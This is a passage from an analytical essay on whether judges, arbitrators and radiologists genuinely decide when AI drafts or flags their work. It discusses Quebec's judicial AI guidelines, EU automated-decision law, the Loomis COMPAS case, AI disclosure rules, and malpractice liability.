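India's Supreme Court had taken a much harder line that same month, in a ruling that Opperman quotes. It held that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if they made no difference to the outcome. This rule is easy to apply and should frighten judges into checking their sources. But it could void a long and careful ruling because of one invented citation. It also detects carelessness rather than delegation, so a judge could let software decide an entire case without breaking the rule, provided that the software cited real precedents. Delegation will become harder to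 detect as models make fewer of the mistakes that exposed the Quebec award.

### What Quebec's judges may use AI for

Quebec's courts have since given their judges more specific advice. By 2024, several Superior Court judges were already using AI tools without oversight, according to the court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project Summary of Results* (2026). Its *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a trial of AI agents with 22 volunteer judges, about 11% of its bench, between December 2025 and March 2026. That March, the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec judge's decision had cited case law that did not exist. This created some urgency, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026).

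On August 31, 2026, the chief judges of the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Quebec and the municipal courts signed joint guidelines, *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The courts' announcement, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), calls them recommendations. They divide the work by task:

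| Judges should not use generative AI to | Judges may consider using it to |
|---|---|
| Reason about the law or determine the outcome | Do administrative work unrelated to judicial reasoning |
| Analyze the facts or assess evidence and credibility | Put facts they have already identified in order of date |
| Write any part of the reasons for a decision | Correct, rephrase or translate their own writing, except draft judgments |
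| Look for outside information that could affect the decision and that the parties have not debated | Summarize testimony or a document without interpreting it, or find information in a specific document |

Even for permitted uses, the judge must check everything against the original source and keep confidential information out of the tool. The courts concede that this checking may cancel out the time saved.

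Before she starts work, a judge can apply a list of tasks more easily than a test of whether she exercised her own judgment. The list is stricter than the rules for human assistants, since Milo could draft reasons for Reynolds but software may not draft them for a Quebec judge. Opperman, by contrast, listed drafting support among the generally accepted uses of AI, as long as the judge verifies the output. Quebec is cautious partly because its courts have not yet approved any secure AI tool for their judges.

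The line is least clear for summaries. The guidelines allow software to reproduce what a witness said, but not to select what is relevant. A one-page summary of two hours of testimony has to leave most of it out, and choosing what to leave out depends on some idea of what matters. A judge can correct that choice by rereading the full transcript, but then she has little need for the summary.

A judge can use an optional checklist attached to the guidelines to check whether she formed her own analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using the tool's text as a starting point for her reasons, and kept a record of her earlier analysis. Reynolds would have met the first condition but not the second.

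### An arbitrator who starts from a machine's draft

People who choose arbitration can agree to much more. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for low-value construction disputes that require no witnesses. As Milo describes it, the software summarizes the submissions and the parties check the summary for accuracy. The software then drafts an award, which a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalizes.

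The human arbitrator here works in the opposite order from Reynolds, because the software writes the draft before she has formed a view. If she studies the submissions and rewrites the draft where she disagrees, she decides the dispute. But if she usually approves it after a quick check for obvious mistakes, the software decides and she acts as a safeguard.

Because the parties agreed to this process, they cannot complain, as in the Quebec case, that they did not get the decision-maker they had chosen. The human still does not decide the dispute, but two companies arguing over a small building bill may be happy with a machine's decision and a human safeguard if the process is cheap and quick. They can also check the summary and correct any misunderstanding before it affects the draft, which a defendant in Utah cannot do before a judge sets bail. A criminal court could not rely on agreement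 to justify such a process, because defendants do not choose to be there.

### European tests of real involvement

European data protection law needs a general test of human involvement, because otherwise an organization could evade the rule on solely automated decisions by paying someone to click "approve". The EU's data protection authorities state in their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) that an organization cannot escape the rule by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's output without actually influencing the result does not count as human involvement.

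The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. Otherwise the applicant would have little protection from either company, because SCHUFA could say that a human at the lender made the decision, and the lender could say that it had not calculated the score.

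The ruling puts less weight on whether a human acted last and more on how far the machine's output determined the result. But the Court gave no figure for how much reliance is too much, and a human's frequent agreement with the machine is not enough to show excessive reliance. Two careful radiologists working independently agree on most mammograms because most are plainly normal.

Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) gives a more detailed test. He calls systems that include a human only as a rubber stamp "quasi-automation", and he proposes seven criteria for telling whether a person has meaningful agency: the time available, the person's qualifications, their liability, the support they receive, how far they have to adapt to the system, their access to information and their authority to change the decision.

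The EU's AI Act addresses this problem by regulating how the software is designed. It classifies tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case, as high-risk, but exempts purely administrative tools. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2027. The duties would ensure that a judge can override the software, which is necessary for real involvement, but they would not show that she ever considers doing so.

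### One minute to approve a draft

Suppose a judge and a radiologist each approve a machine's draft in one minute. The judge's draft resolves a civil dispute with a file of 10,000 words, which she has not read before. The radiologist's draft reports a screening mammogram as normal, and she looks at the images before she signs. The data protection authorities did not write their guidance with judges mainly in mind, and it does not cover criminal courts, but its conditions and Wagner's criteria are useful for comparing the two:

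| Wagner's criterion | The judge | The radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Far too little | Probably enough |
| Qualifications | Yes | Yes |
| Liability | An appeal court can reverse her, but she usually has immunity from damages | A patient may be able to sue |
| Support | Depends on the court's staff | Depends on whether a colleague can give a second opinion |
| Adaptation to the system | High, if the court expects her to keep up with the software | High, if the hospital sets her workload by the software's speed |
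| Access to information | Has the file but has not used it | Has used the images, but may lack the patient's history |
| Authority to change the decision | Yes | Yes |

At 250 words a minute, the judge would need 40 minutes to read the file once. She has the authority and competence that the data protection authorities require, but she has not considered the relevant data. She also breaks the rule in *Morgan*, and the draft has almost certainly determined her ruling. The parties therefore have only skeuomorphic humanity, a human who seems to decide.

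A minute is not unusually short for the radiologist, since radiologists in the German study spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal. She has considered the main evidence, so she passes most of the tests. She would fail if she had read the draft without opening the images, and would probably fail if the examination were a CT scan with several hundred images.

The difference comes from how much there is to examine, and the radiologist does not always have less. A Utah bail judge's file may be short enough to read in a minute. The result also depends on what happened before the draft arrived. If the civil judge had heard the case for two days, made up her mind and told the software what to write, she would have decided the outcome herself. But she would still have left the reasons largely unchecked, the fault Sheehan found in the Quebec award.

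Even a radiologist who passes these tests may not be judging independently. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment looked at every mammogram and were free to disagree with the AI, but its wrong suggestions still misled many of them. The formal tests are much better at identifying a reviewer who had no real opportunity to decide than one who had the opportunity and followed the AI anyway.

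### Why outsiders can rarely tell

The signed ruling a litigant sees, or the signed report a patient sees, can look the same whether the human spent an hour on it or a few seconds. Reynolds's opponents learned about Milo's draft only from a bill, and people discovered the problems in Quebec and Johannesburg by looking up the citations.

The share of drafts that a reviewer changes doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose 1% of a machine's drafts are wrong and a perfect reviewer corrects every one of them. In 100 drafts, the chance that she changes none is

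0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

More than a third of the time, her record would look the same as if she had approved all 100 without reading them. The better the software, the more cases an outsider would need to tell whether she had read them.

The law also usually stops people from questioning officials about how they reached a decision. After the 1936 ruling in *Morgan*, the Secretary of Agriculture answered written questions and testified about how he had reached his decision. He said he had dipped into the bulky record, read the written arguments and talked to his staff, as the US Supreme Court recounted in 1938. He issued a new order in 1939, and the agencies questioned him about that one at a later trial. In 1941 the Court said that he should never have been questioned at that trial, any more than a judge should be. Officials had a duty to consider the evidence personally, but a party who suspected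 that they had not done so could seldom question them about it.

Judges have even more protection. Webber Wentzel notes that South African courts keep their deliberations confidential and presume, without cogent evidence to the contrary, that judges honor their oath. The best evidence would usually be in the judge's drafts and notes, which litigants cannot see. The firm also cites official guidance for England and Wales, under which judges generally need not describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment.

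There are good reasons for this secrecy. A judge should be able to try out an argument and abandon it without having to defend it later, and losing parties would otherwise question judges in every case. But the protection dates from a time when judges could hand work only to a few clerks, who could each write a limited number of drafts, whereas software can now draft rulings for a whole court in an afternoon.

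### Records that would show who decided

AI could make delegation easier to detect than it was with clerks, because software can save the written instructions a judge gives it. Reynolds gave Milo his views in conversation, and the court had to rely largely on his word for it. Saved instructions that set out the result and the main reasons are good evidence that the judge decided first. An instruction only to "write the judgment" suggests that she did not, unless she had recorded her view elsewhere.

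The most convincing record would be a short note the decision-maker saves before she sees the machine's answer. The Quebec checklist suggests something like this, and the German safety net already worked that way for the most suspicious mammograms. Writing the note takes time, but in a bail case a sentence or two might be enough. A court could keep the notes sealed and let an appeal judge open one if a party showed serious grounds for suspicion, which would protect most of the secrecy of deliberation.

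Logs of time and activity are better at disproving involvement than at proving it. A radiologist who never opened the images did not read them, but having them open for five minutes doesn't prove that she did. Comparing the machine's draft with the final version has a similar weakness, since a judge can rewrite every sentence without questioning the result, or correctly leave a good draft unchanged. The Council of Europe's guidelines for courts include traceability as a principle, and the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Such logs help only if they record the human's steps as well as the software's.

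For a reviewer who handles many cases, a court or hospital could also test whether she notices bad drafts. It would mix some drafts with known errors into a set of closed cases and calculate

*D* = P(approves | draft is sound) − P(approves | draft is flawed)

A reviewer who approves everything gets a *D* of zero. So does a reviewer who rejects 10% of drafts at random, even though that override rate looks like evidence of independence. A reviewer who approves 97% of sound drafts and 60% of flawed ones gets 0.37, so her approval depends partly on the draft's content.

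This test suits radiology better than law, because doctors can often establish which reports were wrong, while lawyers may disagree about whether a ruling was wrong. It measures skill as well as involvement. A judge who reads every file and thinks hard about each case might still miss most of the planted errors. She would have decided those cases herself, so a defendant who is owed a human judge would have had one. But a court that employed her to catch the software's mistakes would need another way to catch them.

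## What litigants and patients are told about the machine

Litigants and patients may not know that a judge or doctor used software. The four-cell table of manifest humanity doesn't show whether they know, because it covers only whether the human is visible. A judge who relies on a risk score without mentioning it and a judge who reads the score out in court both count as manifest humanity, as long as each really makes the decision.

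Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser worried that when people are wrong about a human's role, they can't contest decisions properly or debate automation sensibly. Hiding the machine causes the same two problems, because a defendant can't dispute a score she has never heard of, and voters can't object to software they don't know their courts use. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues say that notices, such as privacy policies, are meant to bring people's beliefs closer to how a system works. By that standard, people need to know about the machine as well as the human.

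A second table can show what is missing. In all four cells a human really decides, with a machine's help:

| | The person knows about the machine | The person does not know about the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **The person knows who decides** | A judge cites a risk score at sentencing | A bail judge reads a risk score and never mentions it |
| **The person does not know who decides** | A patient hears that software checked her scan, but not that a radiologist read it | A patient thinks her own doctor read the scan unaided |

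### The unseen radiologist

The doctor a patient sees about a scan is usually not the one who read it, so imaging is a less clear example of manifest humanity than it seems. *Healthcare provider and patient perspectives on diagnostic imaging investigations* describes the contact between radiologists and patients as mostly a "non-relationship".

Many patients don't know who reads their images. Lavaerts, Vandenhout and colleagues surveyed 278 people in the waiting rooms of two Belgian hospitals for *Getting Rid of Patient's Misconceptions About the Radiology Department Using Animated Video* (2021). Among the 171 who had not seen an explanatory video, 66% knew that radiologists interpret the images, and 36% thought their referring doctor did. Only half knew that radiologists have a full medical degree, and 47% expected to meet a radiologist.

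*Optimizing the Radiology Experience through Radiologist–Patient Interaction* (Phillips, Landon and colleagues, 2020) reports similar answers from 49 patients about to have a knee scan in Chicago. While 78% knew that radiologists interpret images, only 48% knew that they are doctors. Breast radiologists meet their patients more often, but this may not make patients much more likely to know that they are doctors. Lavaerts and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in a breast clinic's waiting room in which 86% of patients said radiologists were not doctors.

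A patient may think her own doctor read her scan when a radiologist did. She may then put her questions to someone who has seen only the report. If a screening program stopped having radiologists read normal images, she would not notice the change, because she never knew they were involved. A notice that "AI assisted the radiologist" would also mean little to her.

Better information can help. Among the Belgian patients who saw the video, 94% knew that radiologists interpret images and only 10% thought their referring doctor did. The researchers did not assign patients to watch it, so those who noticed the video may have been more attentive to begin with. In Chicago, patients received a letter with the radiologist's photograph and an invitation to get in touch, but the share who knew what radiologists do stayed at 78%. Before the scan, 85% had said they wanted to be able to contact whoever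 read it, but only one patient called. Phillips and colleagues suggest that knowing they could call may have reassured patients enough, or that patients may not have understood whom they would be calling.

In *The identity and role of the radiologist in 2020*, a survey of European radiologists, 66% thought that their lack of visibility to patients put the profession at risk, although some were content to be a "shadow doctor". Patients have a more practical interest in radiologists' visibility, because they need to know who can answer their questions.

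### A secret formula at sentencing

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Supreme Court of Wisconsin, 2016), the defendant knew that a program called COMPAS had scored him but not how it worked. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included his COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk on all three scales. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

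The judge told Loomis that the COMPAS risk assessment had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, the judge ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret, so he could not check whether his scores were accurate. He also objected that the scores described groups rather than him, and that they took account of his sex. For his argument about secrecy, he relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a confidential report. The US Supreme Court held that this violated due process because the defendant had no chance to deny or explain the report's contents.

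The Wisconsin court rejected all three arguments. Loomis had seen his scores, along with a list of 21 questions and answers on matters such as his 12 previous arrests. He could correct the answers or argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. The judge had the same copy of the report, so it was not evidence that only the court could see.

But this also meant the judge knew no more than Loomis about how the formula worked. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the court didn't know whether COMPAS had compared him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that her own court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. They had also refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

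The court let judges consider COMPAS scores but not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also could not be the determining factor in whether an offender could safely stay in the community, and the judge had to give other reasons that independently supported the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score had to include a written warning that:

- Northpointe had kept secret how the formula weighs each factor.
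- The scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court addressed these warnings to judges. A defendant can read them too, but they don't help him find a mistake in his score. They also give a judge little idea of what to do with a score of eight out of ten, since she learns that it might be too high but not by how much or for whom. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least have given the defendant some reasoning to challenge.

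The trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. If so, it is hard to see how the secrecy harmed Loomis. *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2020) argues that it still wronged him, because he needed to know how the formula worked to decide whether to appeal or campaign against it, and because he had a claim to understand an important event in his own life even if he could do nothing about it. The paper compares this with a kind lie, which can wrong someone even if it spares her feelings and changes nothing she does.

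Showing that a tool is accurate does less to answer the second reason, but that reason may also count against judges, since no judge can fully explain why one defendant struck her as more dangerous than another. A narrower version is that the state should not rely on a method whose explanation exists but is kept from the defendant. This applies to Northpointe, which chose not to disclose its formula, but not to a judge's intuition, which has no formula to disclose.

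Loomis could bring his case only because he knew about the score. Defendants in Dane County's bail trial did not know whether the judge had a score, so they had even less basis for a challenge.

### Whether judges have to disclose AI use

COMPAS scores appear in a report that the defendant can read. But a judge who consults a language model may leave no record of it in the file, so the parties depend on her to tell them she used one.

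California lets judges decide whether to disclose that they used generative AI in deciding a case. Under the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), a judge "should consider whether to disclose" this use if the AI helps create content for the public. A stricter rule for judges' other work and everything that court staff do requires a label, but only if the final version of a public work consists entirely of AI output. A court leaflet written entirely by AI therefore needs a label, while a judge who uses AI to write part of a ruling only has to consider adding one. Someone who rewrites a single paragraph of the leaflet could argue that it no longer needs a label.

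Judges in England and Wales have similar freedom. According to Wiggin's *AI and the judiciary*, a law firm's summary of their October 2025 guidance, a judge who uses AI as a "useful secondary tool" and follows the guidance does not necessarily have to disclose it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) is online to promote transparency and public confidence. In October 2026 the judiciary added a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in which it commits to using AI to support judges' decisions but not to replace them. A litigant can therefore look up how judges may use AI, but may not learn whether her own judge used it.

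Some courts demand more openness about AI from the people who appear before them. Since January 2026, the circuit court in Miami-Dade, Florida, has required disclosure when anyone uses generative AI to prepare a filing (Benjamin, *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*). In November, a UK judge told expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). Under New York's rule, by contrast, lawyers and parties should not have to disclose AI use, because they have the same duties whether or not they use it (quoted in Pospis Law, 2026, *New York Courts' New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology*).

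New York's reasoning could apply to judges too, since a judge is responsible for her ruling however she wrote it. But a ruling can take effect before anyone has checked it for a machine's mistakes, while a filing has no effect until the other side has had a chance to challenge it and a judge has considered it.

The EU's AI Act is firmer. Once its postponed rules on high-risk systems take effect, courts and other organizations that use such systems to make or help make decisions about people will have to tell those people that they do.

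A duty to disclose every use would produce notices that few people would read. If software helps a judge find a precedent, she cites the precedent and the parties can look it up. Disclosure matters more when the machine summarizes the evidence, estimates something about a party or suggests a result, because its influence may not show in the ruling. The principle in *Gardner* suggests that in those cases the judge should tell the parties before she rules, while they can still respond. Disclosure would probably do little harm to perceived fairness, since participants in the experiments on hybrid procedures knew about the algorithm and still rated the procedures about as fair as a human judge alone.

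### Whether patients should consent to AI

Doctors have an older duty to inform patients. A patient's consent to treatment is valid only if the doctor has told her enough to decide. Courts in the UK and roughly half of US states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important. Courts in the other states require them to disclose what a reasonable doctor would.

The law professor Glenn Cohen applied these rules to AI in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Doctors rely on textbooks, past patients and conversations with colleagues without listing them all, and he tentatively concluded that US law does not generally require them to mention AI either. He thought the answer might differ if the patient asks, if the system is especially opaque, if it plays an unusually large role in the decision, or if the hospital uses it to save money rather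 than to improve care.

There is also a medical argument against asking for consent. Reading a scan, unlike surgery, does nothing to the patient's body, and in the German screening study the software's alerts led radiologists to cancers they had at first missed. A woman who refused AI because the word alarmed her would lose that protection.

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020) that patients should be able to opt out. They cite the doctor's role in helping patients act on their own values, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and reasonable concerns about AI's long-term effects on health care. A patient may have such concerns even if the software reads scans well. But a right to refuse is expensive if a hospital has to maintain a separate process without AI for the few patients who use that right.

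The case for telling patients about AI is stronger than the case for asking their permission. The two reasons that Rubel and colleagues give for informing Loomis apply here too. A patient who knows about the software can ask for a second opinion, and even if she has no alternative, she can understand how her doctors reached the diagnosis. The need is greatest when software reports a mammogram that no radiologist has seen. The software then has the kind of outsized role that Cohen had in mind, and a woman who wrongly assumes that someone looked at her mammogram may not think to ask questions.

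### When a doctor's review replaces the notice

Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices to label messages that generative AI writes to patients about their health. The message must also explain how to reach a human. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as is any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed. The law doesn't cover software that only marks a mammogram, because it doesn't write to the patient.

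California accepts review instead of disclosure, but Texas requires both. Since September 2025, Texas practitioners who use AI for diagnosis have had to review the records it creates and tell their patients that they use it. A second Texas law, in effect since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI use in a patient's care no later than the day treatment begins, except in an emergency.

The California exemption makes sense if the label is a safety warning that nobody has checked the message, since that is no longer true once a doctor has reviewed it. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have someone read the messages. But it only works if reviewers catch the errors. In a 2025 simulation by Joshua Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds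 of the errors, and they sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unchanged. In California, such a message would be exempt because a doctor had read it, so the patient would get the error without the warning.

The exemption also depends on the assumption that patients don't care who wrote a message as long as a doctor approved it. This is plausible for a test result, but less so for a sentence such as "I'm so sorry you are going through this", which a patient may take as a sign that her doctor thought about her. A doctor can check that a draft is medically correct, but approving it doesn't mean that the doctor feels the sympathy it expresses.

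### The penalty for disclosing AI use

Doctors have a reason not to volunteer that they use AI. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which 1,276 US adults saw fictional advertisements for a family doctor. Some mentioned that the doctor used AI for diagnosis, treatment or administration, and others did not mention AI. People rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathic, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. This was true even when the doctor used AI only for administration. The effects were fairly small, and the advertisements did not explain how AI might help the patient.

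Disclosure has a similar effect on messages. In a 2025 survey experiment at Duke University by Joanna Cavalier and colleagues, participants slightly preferred replies drafted by AI to replies written by clinicians. Their satisfaction was about a tenth of a point lower on a five-point scale when a label identified AI as the author. More than three-quarters were satisfied whichever label they saw.

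Hiding AI use is also risky. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025), in which people judged professors, managers and others who used AI at work. Those who admitted it lost trust, but those whom someone else exposed lost more. Suppose that disclosing AI use costs a doctor an amount of trust *d*, that exposure costs *x*, and that the chance of exposure is *p*. If trust is all she cares about, she does better to stay silent when

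*p* · *x* < *d*

If being found out harms a doctor who signs an AI-drafted report twice as much as disclosing the AI's role would, the doctor is better off saying nothing unless the chance of being found out is above 50%. That chance is probably far lower, because the patient has little way of finding out. Leaving disclosure to each doctor's judgment therefore rewards those who say nothing.

Requiring every doctor who uses AI to say so would reduce this incentive, because careful users would no longer look worse than those who hide it. In the advertising experiment, participants compared doctors who mentioned AI with doctors who said nothing, and they may have assumed that the silent ones didn't use it. Under such a rule, people might instead trust all doctors a little less, which would be harmful if they then ignored good advice. But the measured effects are small, and a patient who trusts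 her doctor only because she doesn't know about the software hasn't been able to decide whether that trust is justified.

The wording of a notice may matter as much as its existence. People in the German eye-doctor experiments were reassured when the doctor formed an opinion before seeing the software's, so a hospital could tell a patient that a radiologist read her scan and that software then checked the reading. She would also learn that the radiologist exists. The hospital could truthfully give this notice only if its radiologists worked in that order.

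## Who answers when the decision is wrong

Many people want a human to make serious decisions so that someone is accountable for them. Pemberton (2026) calls human judgment and final accountability "non-negotiable" in *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*, an account of a discussion among three judges. On this view, software can't answer for a mistake, so a defendant or patient needs a person who can.

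Answering for a mistake can mean explaining the decision, reversing it or paying for the harm. Judges and doctors do these things very differently:

| | Judge | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| **Explaining the decision** | Often gives reasons, but the parties can rarely question her about them | Talks to the patient, and may have to testify if the patient sues |
| **Reversing it** | A higher court can overturn the ruling | Another doctor can correct the diagnosis, but the delay may already have done harm |
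| **Paying for harm** | Generally immune from damages | Can be liable for negligence, though an insurer or employer often pays |

The person who made a wrong decision clearly has to be the one who explains it. Someone else can reverse the decision, and anyone with money and a legal duty can compensate the people it harmed.

### Appeals and immunity for judges

A litigant who thinks a judge was wrong can ask a higher court to overturn the ruling. This works whether the judge or a machine made the mistake, as the courts in Quebec and Johannesburg showed when they dealt with invented sources. But a defendant who wins on appeal may already have spent weeks in jail. An appeal also corrects only one ruling, so if software gives the same bad advice in 100 cases and five defendants appeal, the other 95 rulings stand.

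Judges in the United States are generally immune from damages for judicial acts, even malicious ones. *Edwards v. Coury* notes that this includes rulings they allegedly took a bribe to make. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an act is judicial if judges normally perform it and the parties dealt with the judge as a judge. Kenneth King, a Michigan judge, did not meet this test when he livestreamed a mock hearing of a 15-year-old who had fallen asleep on a field trip. A federal appeals court ruled that she could sue him, according to Reason's *Michigan judge can be sued for livestreaming a mock hearing* (2026).

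In *Phillips v. Parlade* (2026), a federal court in Nevada considered whether immunity also covers a judge who lets AI decide. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, the state judge in his family law case. He alleged that she had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling, "without any discretionary human thought". He argued that such a ruling was not a judicial act and was clearly outside her jurisdiction.

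Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed Phillips's lawsuit against another judge on August 12. In her opinion, quoted in Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026), Navarro considered whether the act was a normal judicial function, whether it happened in the other judge's chambers, whether the dispute centered on a case before that judge, and whether it arose from dealing with that judge in her official capacity. Issuing a ruling is plainly a normal judicial function, and the dispute was about Phillips's own case. Phillips had not alleged that anything happened outside the judge's chambers, and he cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction.

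The court held only that Parlade was immune even if the allegation that she had used AI was true. It did not decide whether she had used it or whether a judge may lawfully hand a decision to AI. Berman (2026) adds in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies* that no fact in the decision supports the allegation. Eugene Volokh points out in *Reason* that a litigant can still raise such a complaint on appeal, ask a higher court to order the judge to act properly, or seek disciplinary proceedings.

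Whether a judge is immune depends on the kind of act she performed, not on how she reached her decision. A higher court could therefore overturn a ruling because a machine had made it, without the judge who signed it owing the litigant any damages.

The case also helps explain why courts protect judges from lawsuits. It was at least the tenth federal lawsuit Phillips had filed over state court proceedings, and he had won none, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025). Without immunity, every disappointed litigant could make a judge defend herself, and she might start to favor whichever side was more likely to sue. But with immunity, only appeals and discipline deter a judge from delegating her decisions, and both depend on someone finding out that she did.

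### What negligence law expects of doctors

Doctors have no such immunity. To win a negligence case, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused her injury. A wrong diagnosis is not enough, because competent doctors also misdiagnose patients.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2024), in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*, use an invented example to show how this standard applies when doctors use AI. A doctor can give a migraine patient the usual drug or a riskier one that might work better, and software recommends one of them. If the patient is harmed, liability depends mainly on which drug the doctor chose. She is probably not liable if she prescribed the usual drug, even if she overrode a correct recommendation, but she probably is if she prescribed the riskier one, even if she was following the software. Her legally safest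 course is therefore to use AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway.

Price and colleagues expect this to change as following AI advice becomes part of normal care. A 2024 restatement of US malpractice law could speed up the change. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* quotes the restatement's rule that doctors must provide competent care, and that it is no defense that many others are equally deficient. If software made diagnosis much safer, a doctor who ignored it might not be able to defend herself by showing that her colleagues did too.

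English courts judge medical negligence by whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, and whether that opinion is logical. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that doctors are not obliged to follow software just because it is more accurate on average. She would expect a doctor to follow it, or explain why not, only if regulators had approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence had endorsed it, and the doctor could understand in medical terms why it made its recommendation. The doctor could justify departing from that recommendation if the patient differed from those the software was designed for, but not on the basis of unease alone.

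Berz thinks a doctor who followed endorsed software would usually have acted reasonably, unless the doctor used it for the wrong purpose or ignored evidence against its answer. Berz's condition about understanding protects doctors from having to follow software whose reasoning they can't see. But it could also excuse a doctor who ignored a very accurate program because it couldn't show how it reached its answer. Someone who cares only about results would find that hard to accept.

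Courts may soon have to settle these questions. The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

### Jurors and the radiologist who disagreed

A radiologist cannot defend herself by pointing to a standard treatment, as a doctor who prescribed the usual drug can. If she is sued for missing an abnormality, a jury has to decide whether a competent radiologist would have seen it, and the jury may treat a correct alert from the software as proof that she should have.

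Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this with more than 1,300 members of the public, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes. Participants acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment, and the patient died. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether jurors learned how often it was wrong. The results for the brain bleed were:

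| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its negative results were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed, but the radiologist disagreed | Nearly 75% |

Jurors blamed the radiologist most when the AI had found the bleed, even though she missed the same bleed every time. This is partly reasonable, because a warned radiologist has more reason to look again. But the jurors knew this alert was right, while a radiologist has to decide whether to believe an alert without knowing if it is.

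People also judged the radiologist by when and how often she read the scan. In a second experiment with the brain case, reported in Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), 282 people read that the AI had flagged the scan and the radiologist had found no bleeding. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty when she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when she had also read it before seeing the AI's result. Reading the scan first helps a radiologist form an independent view, so the legal incentive here favors good practice, although a second reading takes time.

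### Whether liability makes doctors defer

Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, thinks the risk of being sued discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. If you disagree and are wrong, he said, "this will be used against you". A radiologist who doubts an alert can protect herself by ordering another test, which causes the patient worry and discomfort and adds a cost that everyone shares.

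This pressure pushes radiologists to follow the software's alerts more than its reassurances. If the software reports a scan as normal and the radiologist suspects a tumor, she can order a test with little fear of a lawsuit. Liability is therefore more likely to produce unnecessary tests than to make her ignore her own suspicions. Some of the extra tests will find real disease, as the German screening study's safety net did, but fear of lawsuits doesn't help her tell which alerts are worth following.

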